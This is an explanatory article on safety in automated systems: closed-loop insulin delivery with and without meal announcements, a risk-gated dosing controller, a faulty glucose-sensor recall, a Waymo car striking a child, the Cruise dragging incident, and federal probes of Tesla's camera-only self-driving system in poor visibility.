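Automation helps considerably even when the wearer has to announce meals. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven randomised trials of one hybrid system. The system increased time in range by 11.75 percentage points, or about 2.8 hours a day. It did not significantly change the time spent below 70 mg/dL during the day.

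A hybrid system can still fail to keep glucose in range for hours after a meal if the user takes no dose for it. In *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro*, adults with type 1 diabetes ate a standard meal at 11:00 without a mealtime dose. Between 09:00 and 17:00, their glucose was in range 39.9% of the time with standard insulin and 49.3% with the faster type. The difference could be due to chance, since only 17 people provided data. Hypoglycaemia was rare with both insulins, so the main problem was high glucose, which develops more slowly and is less immediately dangerous.

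The best evidence on removing announcements comes from CLOSE IT, a randomised trial by Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues, in *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*. Adults used an open-source system with meal announcements for 12 weeks, and then half of them stopped announcing meals for another 12. In preliminary results described by Lal and colleagues, time in range at the end was 66% without announcements and 69% with them. After adjustment, it was 2.2 points lower without announcements, or about half an hour a day, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.2 points lower to 1.7 points higher. This met the trial's standard for noninferiority, meaning "not meaningfully worse". *Fully Artificial Pancreas Falls Short of Achieving Noninferiority to Hybrid System* (AJMC, 2021) reports that an earlier fully automated system failed a noninferiority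 test against a hybrid system with carbohydrate counting.

Both CLOSE IT averages for time in range were just below the usual clinical target of 70%, and the trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets. In a smaller study, Pancreas4ALL, 16 adolescents at a residential camp spent three days with exact meal announcements, three with rough ones and three with none. Average time in range was between 80% and 83% in all three conditions, but the study was too small to detect modest differences.

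Manufacturers' newer systems require less input from the wearer, though some still need meal announcements. Insulet, which makes the Omnipod pump, reports 77% time in range with its next algorithm and 73% with the current one among people with type 1 diabetes aged 14 or over. The glucose target was 100 mg/dL with the next algorithm and 110 with the current one, so the lower target may explain some of the gain. Bellini (2026) reports in *Diabetes Dialogue* that a three-phase trial in 24 adults suggests MiniMed's Vivera algorithm may meet glucose targets without announcements. For type 2 diabetes, where many people still make some insulin, Insulet has begun a large trial of a system that needs no announcements and plans to launch it in 2028.

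### A risk score for every dose

Announcements supply information that a glucose history lacks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, test how well a controller can do without them and without tracking a belief. Every three minutes, it chooses from a fixed list of doses:

1. Summarise the last eight readings and the doses between them, a window of 24 minutes. The summary includes the current glucose reading, its trend, the previous dose and a decaying total of earlier insulin.
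2. For each dose on the list, predict a risk ρ between 0 and 1 that glucose will soon become unsafe.
3. Discard every dose whose risk is above 0.25.
4. Estimate the long-run value of each remaining dose with five neural networks. Call the highest estimate Q⁺ and the lowest Q⁻, and combine them as Q = (1 − ρ) Q⁺ + ρ Q⁻.
5. Give the dose with the highest Q. If step 3 discarded every dose, give the one with the lowest risk.

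The combined value gives more weight to the pessimistic estimate as risk rises, but the cut-off in step 3 removes every dose with a risk above 0.25, so the optimistic estimate always has at least three-quarters of the weight. Suppose the five networks value a riskless dose at between 5 and 6, and a dose with a risk of 0.25 at between 0 and 9. Their combined values are 6 and 0.75 × 9 = 6.75, so the controller gives the riskier dose, on which the networks disagree more. A controller that always used the lowest estimate would choose the riskless dose.

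Training adds some caution by subtracting a penalty for predicted risk from the reward. Hard-coded rules also withhold insulin when glucose is clearly low or falling, and a rule-based controller chooses the first doses during training. Liu and colleagues don't test the system without the hard-coded rules, so it's unclear how much of its safety comes from the learned risk score.

### Simulated patients and clinical targets

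The experiments used a well-known diabetes simulator with ten virtual adults and ten virtual adolescents. The controller trained on each patient for a month, then ran for 14 days. The clinical targets in the table come from *Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System in Asian Patients*. All figures are percentages of time.

| Controller | Adults: in range | Adults: below 70 | Adults: above 180 | Adolescents: in range | Adolescents: below 70 | Adolescents: above 180 |
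|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical target | over 70 | under 4 | under 25 | over 70 | under 4 | under 25 |
| Risk-gated | 82.0 | 4.2 | 13.8 | 71.6 | 11.2 | 17.2 |
| Classical (PID) | 80.4 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 66.6 | 20.3 | 13.1 |
| Belief planner | 74.4 | 11.6 | 14.0 | 56.9 | 10.0 | 33.1 |
| PPO (standard learning) | 77.3 | 2.2 | 20.5 | 65.7 | 13.8 | 20.5 |
| Safe-PPO | 76.0 | 1.9 | 22.1 | 66.3 | 13.3 | 20.4 |
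| Meal-dose calculator | 58.4 | 26.3 | 15.3 | 54.8 | 21.3 | 24.0 |

The risk-gated controller kept both groups in range the longest. But with it, the adults' average time below 70 mg/dL narrowly missed the clinical target, while PPO and Safe-PPO met all three adult targets. The virtual adolescents using the risk-gated controller spent 11.2% of the time below 70 mg/dL, or about 2.7 hours a day, which is almost three times the limit. No controller came close to meeting that limit for adolescents.

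The averages also hide large differences between patients. Adults' time in range had a standard deviation of 12.0 points with the risk-gated controller and 18.8 with the PID controller, so a 1.6-point advantage averaged over ten patients means little without a patient-by-patient comparison. Adults' time below 70 averaged 4.2%, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. If these are deviations between patients, as the paper's table implies, at least one virtual adult must have spent 15% or more of the time below 70. By the same arithmetic, at least one adolescent spent 21% or more, about five hours a day.

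Some of the competitors appear weak. The meal-dose calculator comes from research on announced meals, yet it left adults below 70 mg/dL for 26.3% of the time. In *Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System in Asian Patients*, real people using a hybrid system spent 1.8% of the time below range after 24 weeks. The 26.3% figure is therefore stronger evidence about this version of the calculator than about the value of announcing meals.

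The belief planner is harder to judge. Liu and colleagues don't describe its model of the body, how it represents the belief or how far ahead it plans, and they cite only a 1998 survey of POMDP applications for it. A planner with the right model, exact beliefs and unlimited computing time would do at least as well on its own objective as any controller limited to a window. So the belief planner's poor results must come from approximations, a wrong model or a different objective, and they don't show that tracking a belief is a bad idea.

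The new controller was much faster than the planner. Total run time fell from 1,351 seconds to 144 for adults and from 1,346 to 136 for adolescents, and each decision took 4.4 milliseconds instead of 61.9. PID and PPO took about 80 seconds in total. Both the new controller and the planner are fast enough on the laptop used in the tests, since decisions are three minutes apart. The time saved would matter more on a small processor inside a pump.

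### What the risk score predicts

Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.998 between their predictor's risk estimates and the actual risk, with both values on the same side of the 0.25 cut-off in 98% of steps. But they calculated the "actual" risk by putting the next glucose value into the controller's own risk formula. The predictor therefore only had to anticipate a reading three minutes away, and even a fast change of 2 mg/dL per minute moves glucose by only 6 mg/dL in that time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is not an independent clinical test. A better test would measure how often a dose with a given risk score leads to hypoglycaemia over the next few hours.

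The paper's theory has a similar weakness. It defines the risk of a dose as the probability that glucose will be too low at the next step, three minutes later. Insulin under the skin does almost nothing in that time, so by this definition a huge dose is about as safe as none. The score used in the experiments must reflect more than this next-step risk, because raising its cut-off could substantially increase the time glucose spent below 70 mg/dL.

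In the same accuracy test, the predicted risk was above the cut-off in 47.6% of steps. If that is the risk of the dose the controller gave, then every dose was above the cut-off in those steps, and the controller chose the one with the lowest predicted risk, regardless of the value estimates.

### Hours of insulin, minutes of history

Injected insulin acts for several hours, so a dose can leave the 24-minute window before most of its effect has occurred. If the remaining effect halves every hour, 76% is left after 24 minutes. The decaying insulin total can account for these earlier doses if it includes them, but the paper doesn't specify how far back the total goes. The paper's error bound relies on filter stability and is small only if old information largely fades within 24 minutes.

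A controller can't tell from the insulin total how much food is left to absorb. Suppose two people have each had steady glucose of 120 mg/dL for half an hour and have three units of active insulin. One still has a large meal to absorb and needs all three units. The other has almost finished absorbing a small meal, and their glucose is about to fall far below range. Only the second person needs sugar, but the controller sees the same recent glucose readings and insulin total for both.

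Results changed little when Liu and colleagues tried slightly different window lengths. That may mean 24 minutes is enough, or that the controller gets most of its information from the latest reading, the trend and the insulin total. The test also had four meals at about the same times every day. A harder test would vary mealtimes, skip meals and change insulin sensitivity after training.

### The same controller in a navigation task

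Liu and colleagues also tested the method on two simulated navigation tasks, in which a robot earns reward for progress and incurs a cost for unsafe behaviour:

| Task | Controller | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | Risk-gated | 5.39 | 36.9 |
| Reach a goal | PPO | 11.37 | 109.9 |
| Reach a goal | Belief planner | −0.71 | 101.5 |
| Move in a circle | Risk-gated | 10.86 | 106.5 |
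| Move in a circle | PPO | 25.15 | 278.5 |
| Move in a circle | Belief planner | 9.53 | 237.2 |

The risk-gated controller cut PPO's cost by about two-thirds in each task but earned less than half of PPO's reward. It had the highest ratio of reward to cost among the 11 methods, but it still exceeded the benchmark's customary cost limit of 25, which the paper uses as the reference value for its normalised costs. Its cost was 48% above the limit in the first task and more than four times the limit in the second. Several other methods had lower costs in the second task, though they also earned less reward. Two of the competing methods, TRPO-Lag and RCPO, have identical averages and spreads in both tasks, which suggests an error in the table or the experiment.

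### When the sensor reads falsely low

All these controllers rely on the glucose sensor, whose errors can persist for days. In November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced a correction for some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors because they could give falsely low readings. The correction covered about 3 million sensors in the United States, all from one production line, and Abbott estimated that about half had already expired or been used. By then, it had received reports worldwide of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths potentially associated with the fault, of which 57 events and no deaths were in the United States.

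The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later placed the recall in Class I, its most serious category. In the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, reported serious injuries had risen to 860 by 7 January 2026, and reported deaths remained at seven. According to an FDA recall record, the fault came from a manufacturing problem that may cause carbon to build up in the sensor. The injury reports don't prove that the sensor caused each injury, and neither Abbott nor the FDA says how many of the people in them used automated insulin delivery.

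The FDA warns that users may eat too much carbohydrate or skip insulin when they trust a falsely low reading. An automated system could withhold insulin by itself for the same reason. Suppose a sensor always reads 60 mg/dL too low and the controller's target is 110. The controller would hold the reading at 110 and the wearer's true glucose at 170. If it suspends insulin at a reading of 70 to protect against hypoglycaemia, it would do so at a true level of 130, depriving the wearer of insulin they need.

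The system's own records would not reveal the problem, because this sensor would report every true level from 130 to 240 mg/dL as within the target range. The displayed time in range could be excellent even if the wearer's glucose was poorly controlled. More readings from the same sensor wouldn't help. Liu and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this case, since it assumes either no sensor noise or independent errors that average to zero.

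A sensor that reads falsely high is a more immediate danger in a closed loop, because the controller responds with insulin it can't take back. Either way, the controller needs a measurement whose errors are independent of the sensor's. The FDA and Abbott tell users to check with a blood glucose meter when a reading doesn't match their symptoms or expectations. This check depends on the wearer noticing something wrong, which is hardest during sleep.

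### A second sensor or a meal announcement

A second sensor can detect many faults in the first, but a disagreement between the two doesn't show which one is right. The controller could then give only cautious doses and prompt the user for a fingerstick, a blood test with a separate meter. Suppose 1% of sensors are faulty. If faults are independent, both sensors are faulty in 0.01% of pairs. But if all the faulty sensors come from a line that supplies 5% of boxes, so that 20% of that line's sensors are faulty, two sensors from the same box are both faulty in 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.2% of cases, 20 times as often. A sensor of a different make, or an occasional fingerstick, gives better protection than a second sensor from the same box.

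Two accurate glucose sensors would give the controller little advance information about a meal, because both would show the same rise after roughly the same delay. If the user announces the meal, the controller gets this information before glucose changes, but the announcement can't reveal a faulty sensor.

In CLOSE IT, announcing meals added an estimated half an hour or so a day in range on average, and the confidence interval allows for up to an hour and a half. Some people will gladly give that up to stop counting carbohydrate, but others, especially those who eat large meals, may lose more than the average. A rough announcement may keep much of the benefit. In one trial that Lal and colleagues describe, 32 adults entered every meal as 50 grams of carbohydrate and took a fixed dose that suited their usual meals. They were in range 79% of the time, compared with 73% on conventional treatment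 without automation. The trial didn't compare this with exact counting in the same automated system, so it can't show how much time in range they lost by using the rough figure.

Meal announcements can also be wrong. If one unit of insulin covers 10 grams of carbohydrate, a person who announces 60 grams but eats only 30 gets three units too many, the same overdose that lowered the wearer's glucose from 180 mg/dL to 45 in the earlier example. Some users of open-source systems therefore take only a small dose at the start of a meal and let the controller supply the rest as glucose rises.

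## A child behind a parked car: driving past what cannot be seen

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. She got up and walked to the side of the road with minor injuries.

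The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation five days later. Its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), describes the SUV as double-parked. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, has since reviewed video from the school and the car. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes five vehicles queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly between it and the SUV in front. A double-parked SUV is unusual enough to serve as a warning, but cars routinely pass queues like this one.

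### Reaction and caution

Waymo says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. That figure came from the company's earlier model of human driving, NIEON (a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict), according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026). Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues explain in *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system* that NIEON copies the automated car's behaviour until the conflict begins. The simulated human therefore also arrives at 17 mph, and the comparison measures only how well each driver reacts once the child is visible.

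NHTSA is asking whether, in the seconds before that, the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. A driver who reacts very well can still have been going too fast.

If the car and the simulated human both brake at 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), the difference between hitting the girl at 6 mph and at 14 mph corresponds to braking about 0.3 seconds later. If the car started to brake 0.2 seconds after she appeared, the simulated human started after 0.5 seconds, and she was about 5.1 metres ahead when she appeared. A human with that slower reaction who had been driving at 12 mph would have stopped within 4.7 metres, without hitting her.

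At one or two miles an hour slower, the car could have stopped before hitting the girl, provided that she appeared equally far ahead. Braking distance is proportional to the square of the speed, so under steady braking, slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes the same distance as stopping from √(17² − 6²), or about 16 mph. From any speed below that, the car would have stopped in time with the same reaction time and braking rate, whatever those were. But a lower speed would also have changed when the car arrived, so the calculation can't establish what would have happened that morning.

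The collision happened in a 25-mph zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15-mph zone. The NTSB doesn't give the car's speed inside the slower zone. If the car left that zone at 15 mph and accelerated gently, at about 0.9 m/s², it would have reached 17 mph before it had to brake, so the published figures are consistent with it having obeyed the lower limit. They also show that obeying the limits was not enough to prevent the collision.

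Waymo's comparison is a demanding test of reaction, since Scanlon and colleagues note that no real driver is always attentive. They simulated 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes in Arizona, and the Waymo software prevented 12 collisions while NIEON prevented 10. In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a successor to NIEON, the Reference Driver (ReD), which can also model how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids conflicts. Answering NHTSA's question requires that kind of model, but Waymo's announcement doesn't include a ReD estimate for Santa Monica.

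Neither federal investigation had reported a conclusion by June 2026, and NTSB still listed the crash as under investigation in September. NHTSA has asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones and groups of children, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a separate recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026, which concerns school buses.

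### A speed limit set by the view

A car that can't see behind an obstacle can still choose a speed at which it could stop for someone who appears. Let v be its speed, t the time from the pedestrian's appearance to the start of braking, a the braking rate, and d the distance from the front of the car to the pedestrian's path when she becomes visible. The car travels vt before the brakes act. It then takes v/a seconds to stop at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). To stop in time, it needs

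vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d

and the highest speed that satisfies this is

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

With an illustrative reaction time of t = 0.2 seconds and braking of a = 7 m/s², the maximum speed is 7.9 metres per second (17.6 mph) for a gap of 6 metres and 5.2 (11.7 mph) for a gap of 3 metres. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², as on a wet road, the maximum speeds for the same gaps fall to 5.6 and 3.5 metres per second.

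The gap depends partly on where the car drives. A child might be standing half a metre beyond the front of a parked van and half a metre in from its outer side. A camera on the front of the car, passing one metre out from the van, first sees her from 1.5 metres away. From two metres out, it sees her from 2.5 metres, and the permitted speed rises from 3.4 to 4.7 metres per second. The car can therefore gather information by moving sideways. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) mentions changing lanes for this purpose, though traffic often leaves no room for it.

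### Does expecting the worst stop the car?

A car that assumes a pedestrian at the edge of every hidden area loses little time passing a single parked van, although the usual objection to such worst-case planning is that the car would hardly move. If it is travelling at 10 metres per second, slows to 5.2 for a three-metre stretch and then speeds up again, changing speed at a comfortable 2 m/s², it loses about 1.4 seconds. The delay is longer on a 200-metre street lined with parked cars, where it would have to stay at 5.2 throughout and take 38 seconds instead of 20.

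The objection is stronger for someone who runs out when the car is already closer than d. The car then can't stop short of her path, but it may still be able to stop before she gets there. If the car leaves a clearance y between its side and the parked vehicles, and the pedestrian moves at speed u, she reaches the car's path y/u seconds after she appears. The car stops in t + v/a seconds, so it must keep to

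v ≤ a(y/u − t)

The following limits use the same illustrative reaction time and braking rate as before:

| Clearance | Pedestrian walks at 1.5 m/s | Pedestrian runs at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 3.3 m/s (7.3 mph) | 0.9 m/s (2.1 mph) |
| 2 metres | 7.9 m/s (17.7 mph) | 3.3 m/s (7.3 mph) |
| 3 metres | 12.6 m/s (28.2 mph) | 5.6 m/s (12.5 mph) |

With one metre of clearance and a running child at every gap, driving the 200-metre street takes over three and a half minutes. If the child can run faster than 5 metres per second, the highest safe speed is zero. The objection therefore holds for the strictest version of the worst case on a narrow street, but not for most others. The outcome depends on which pedestrian the designer chooses to prepare for, and that choice is a judgement about acceptable risk that cannot be derived from a formula.

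### Remembering what could be hidden

A planner can avoid some unnecessary caution by remembering what it has already seen. The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) tracks the set of states that hidden road users could be in, much as a shield tracks a belief support. At each step, it expands the set to include everywhere those road users could have moved and removes the places the car can now see are empty. If the last 30 metres of a side street were empty a second ago, a hidden car with a top speed of 15 metres per second must still be at least 15 metres from the junction.

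This memory helps less with pedestrians. A moving car must have come from somewhere, but a child may have been standing between two parked cars all along, so seeing nobody emerge for ten seconds doesn't mean the gap is empty.

Nyberg and colleagues' planner also accounts for what the car will see later, using a tree of possible speeds and observations. In the optimistic branch, visible road users move as predicted and nobody emerges. The other branches cover the conservative set of possible movements, and the car must always have a response that avoids a collision. The car can therefore keep moving towards a hidden area as long as it will be able to see inside before it has to commit. Ignoring future observations would be the opposite mistake to that of the QMDP rule for aircraft, which assumed that the next observation would reveal everything. The car would brake for hazards that it will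 have ruled out by the time it arrives.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving*, use a similar pair of plans. They calculate where imaginary "phantom" vehicles could go, derive a speed limit from that, and compute an exploratory path and a fallback path together. Joint planning affects comfort as well as safety. A separate safety filter can prevent the collision on its own, but Nyberg and colleagues warn that if the main planner doesn't anticipate the filter, the result may be an uncomfortable last-moment intervention.

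Their guarantee assumes that the car correctly detects everything in its line of sight, and it covers only hidden road users who obey the rules. Santa Monica police said that the girl entered the road outside an available crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. If the designer's rules say that pedestrians use crosswalks, the proof doesn't cover her. The designer could extend the proof to children who run out anywhere, but the car would then have to drive at the lower speeds in the table above.

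### Weighing the chance that someone is there

Wang and colleagues limit the probability of a collision instead, because a demand for zero risk may leave the car unable to move until it has seen the whole hidden area. They estimate Ψ, the probability that the car stays safe over a long horizon given what it can observe. To do this, they simulate many passes in which pedestrians may emerge, let the car drive normally until one is visible and then brake hard, and count the share of passes without a collision. With ε as the tolerated risk, the controller may choose only actions for which

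expected change in Ψ per step ≥ −η (Ψ − (1 − ε))

where η is a constant between 0 and 1. Take a tolerance of 1% and η = 0.5. If the safety probability is 99.6%, an action may lower it by at most 0.3 percentage points in the next step. If it has already dropped to 98.8%, the next action has to raise it by at least 0.1 points. The car slows down as it approaches a hidden area because the rule acts on the predicted risk, before anyone is visible.

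Even a risk too small to confirm easily in simulation can add up across a fleet. According to NHTSA, 3,067 vehicles used the Santa Monica car's software. If each passed 500 gaps between parked cars a day, a tolerance of one collision per million gaps would permit about 1.5 collisions a day.

The guarantee is also an average over the situations the car might be in. As with the rover's cost limit, a low risk on quiet streets can offset a high one outside a school. The remedy is to make the probability of a child running out depend on the surroundings. If a child runs out at one gap in a million on an ordinary street and at one in ten thousand during drop-off, driving past the same gap at the same speed carries 100 times the risk. The visible children, the crossing guard and the time of day were all evidence about the child the car could not see, and NHTSA is in effect asking whether the software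 used it.

A car that learns to drive from examples may have trouble learning to slow down for hazards it cannot see. Wang and colleagues point out that it cannot learn a direct link between a dangerous object and the right response when the object is not in the sensor data. When a human driver slows beside a queue of cars, the recording shows no hazard, so the learner can explain the braking only by connecting it with the school.

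### Evidence from tests

Tests of these planners have to measure unnecessary caution as well as collisions, because a planner could avoid hitting anyone by never letting the car move. Wang and colleagues compared their method with a few others in CARLA, a driving simulator, and report a better balance between safety and performance. Nyberg and colleagues demonstrated theirs in a simulated scenario, where it slowed in advance and avoided a collision without the excess caution of a fixed worst-case plan. Zheng and colleagues tested their planner on real vehicles at junctions with blocked views. These results suggest that planning for hidden road users does not have to bring cars to a halt. But they come from single junctions, which have one or two hidden areas, while a residential street can have one every few metres.

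The choice of measure can also make a planner look better than it is. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) tests a car against simulated pedestrians who hesitate, turn back, stop in the road, speed up suddenly or rush out when the car is already close. It measures efficiency as the average time the car takes to get past, counting only successful runs. A planner that fails in the slow, difficult cases could therefore look quicker than one that handles them.

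Two tests from November 2026 separate reaction from caution more carefully. *OnCue* (2026) generates scenes in which a hidden road user emerges and the planner has one, two or three seconds to respond. It keeps everything else the same, including the street, the car's route and the point of contact. In 291 such situations, 45 of them with pedestrians, longer warnings greatly reduced collisions for a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed. With the illustrative values used above, a car takes 1.3 seconds to stop from 17 mph, so it can stop fully with two seconds' warning but not with one. A car that slows down before a child runs out needs less time to stop.

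*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) scores a driving model's behaviour before a pedestrian emerges separately from its response afterwards. It checks whether the model eases off at the right moment on the approach, whether it brakes unnecessarily before anyone appears, and how it responds from half a second before the pedestrian emerges to a quarter of a second after. Each scene has a paired version in which the car should resume its speed. A model that brakes hard at every parked van would score badly on unnecessary braking, and one that reacts quickly but never eases off would score badly on anticipation. Such a test of the Santa Monica case would address both NHTSA's question and Waymo's.

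Nyberg and colleagues list three earlier Waymo collisions with road users who were hidden from view: a car behind a bus in October 2023, a cyclist behind a delivery truck in February 2024, and a turning vehicle behind an SUV in April 2024. The injuries were minor, and the reports assign no blame. The human drivers and riders involved did not avoid the collisions either.

### A person under the car

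A collision can itself hide someone, because the car's body may block the sensors' view of the person it has hit. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and knocked her into a driverless car operated by Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor. Electrek's *Waymo says its robotaxis are up to 25x safer for pedestrians* (2025) notes that the Cruise car did not cause the crash. What it did next made her injuries worse. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise commissioned to investigate, found a series of wrong inferences:

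1. The software detected a collision but classified it as an impact on the side of the car.
2. It did not track the pedestrian, who was now partly underneath, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs.
3. It responded as it would to a minor side collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Pulling over is often sensible, since a car that stays in its lane may cause another crash. But it is safe only if no one is under the car, and the software had got that wrong. If moving with someone underneath does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking the lane, the car should move only when the probability that someone is there is below 0.1%. No reasonable estimate could have been that low, because a pedestrian had just been in front of the car, the car had just hit something, and she was nowhere in the open.

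Nyberg and colleagues have the right idea in maintaining a set of possible states. When a visible road user disappears from view, their method moves that person into the hidden set instead of deleting them. Their planner doesn't model the space under a car, but the same approach would have kept "under the car" as a possible location until an observation ruled it out. The leg images also show that the sensors were only part of the problem, because the estimator failed to use evidence it had.

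Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars in November 2023 so that they would stay where they were after such a collision. By then the company had lost its permits to operate driverless cars in California, and Electrek reports that Cruise was later found to have misled investigators about the crash.

In Santa Monica, the Waymo car kept braking after the impact and stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the curb. This situation was easier to interpret than the one in San Francisco because the girl had fallen in front of the car's sensors and walked away. NHTSA is nevertheless examining both the car's speed before the impact and its response afterward.

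## Cameras alone or cameras with radar and lidar: driving in glare and fog

Glare, fog or dust can spoil a camera image and hide a hazard directly in front of a car. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four crashes in reduced visibility. One of them killed a pedestrian, according to The Verge's *Feds are investigating Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ crashes in reduced visibility* (2024). FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. It relies on cameras alone because Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021.

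In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, its last step before it closes a case or presses for a recall. NHTSA's opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person died and another was hurt. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related. The alleged defect is in FSD's degradation detection system, rather than the missing radar itself. Tesla developed this system when it began to drop radar, and it allegedly fails to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver.

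### Judging an image by the image itself

The detector has to infer from camera images when the images are too poor to rely on, but whatever impairs them may also remove the evidence of the impairment. Fog can look like a pale sky above an empty road, and glare can hide a car while leaving the rest of the image sharp.

When the software detects no car ahead, the probability that one is there depends on how well the camera can see. Suppose a stopped car is ahead in 10% of cases, and the software detects it 99% of the time in clear air but only 20% of the time in glare. If the software detects nothing, the probability of a stopped car is 0.1 × 0.01 ÷ (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9) = 0.1% in clear air and 0.1 × 0.8 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) = 8.2% in glare. A controller that mistakes glare for clear air underestimates the risk by a factor of more than 70.

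A more sensitive detector gives more false alarms. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and the detector catches 95% of those minutes but also gives an alarm in 1% of the others. Only about 9% of its alarms are then real, and the driver gets a false one about every 100 minutes. Drivers soon ignore such alarms, so a designer has a reason to make the detector less sensitive or the alert less intrusive. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks why. It also asks how Tesla reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards.

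A correct alarm can still come too late. At 65 mph (29 metres per second), a car travels 87 metres if the driver takes three seconds to look up, understand the warning and brake. It travels another 60 metres while braking at 7 m/s². The driver therefore needs the warning about five seconds before the car would reach a stopped vehicle. If fog limits the view to 50 metres, a warning given only once the vehicle is visible comes too late, so the detector has to recognise the fog itself.

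The stopping formula used earlier for hidden pedestrians also applies here. With a 50-metre view, it gives a maximum speed of 56 mph for software that reacts in 0.2 seconds, but only 29 mph for a driver who needs three seconds. A camera-only car could be safe in fog if it correctly estimated how far it could see and slowed down accordingly. It has to go much slower if it relies on a person who may not be looking to catch the hazards it misses.

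### Late warnings and lost vehicles

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on a fatal crash that had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which could mean an earlier warning rather than an avoided crash. NHTSA does not explain why the update would have made no difference in the other six, either in its opening summary or in its summary closing the first phase. The updated detector may not detect the conditions in those crashes, or may detect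 them too late for the driver to act. NHTSA is concerned about both the original detector and the updated one.

Tesla announced another remedy, "direct photon-counting", and said in April 2025 that it eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. The name suggests software that uses the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. Raw readings can preserve detail that processing would discard, but they can't recover anything from a pixel saturated by the sun. When NHTSA closed the first phase, it did not know which vehicles had the updated system.

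### "Radar Saves Us"

The fourth part of NHTSA's information request of 2 July 2026 concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had supplied in the first phase. NHTSA considers it relevant to changes in the detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system in conditions like those of the nine crashes. The agency asked for every message about the document, the supporting reports and the test records.

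Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) guesses that the document contains Tesla's own evidence that radar detects things cameras miss. The document's title fits that guess, but it would also fit a proposal that Tesla tested and rejected. Nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell which without the text.

Other parts of the request would be more useful for comparing sensors. NHTSA asks for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately it measures speed in each. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and which conditions it can't recognise. NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether they exaggerate what the system can do. In one, Tesla wrote that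 FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including the one about "Radar Saves Us". By early December, no public answer, recall or closure had appeared. Tesla may have answered confidentially, since NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that an earlier reply was entirely confidential.

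### What each sensor measures

A camera records light from the surroundings. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, and radar does much the same with radio waves. Waymo's cars carry all three.

| Sensor | Measures directly | Has to infer | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Direction, brightness and colour of light | Distance and speed | Glare, darkness, fog, dust, a dirty lens |
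| Lidar | Direction and distance | Usually speed, and what the object is | Fog, dust, falling snow |
| Radar | Distance and relative speed | Shape, and what the object is | Coarse detail, stray reflections |

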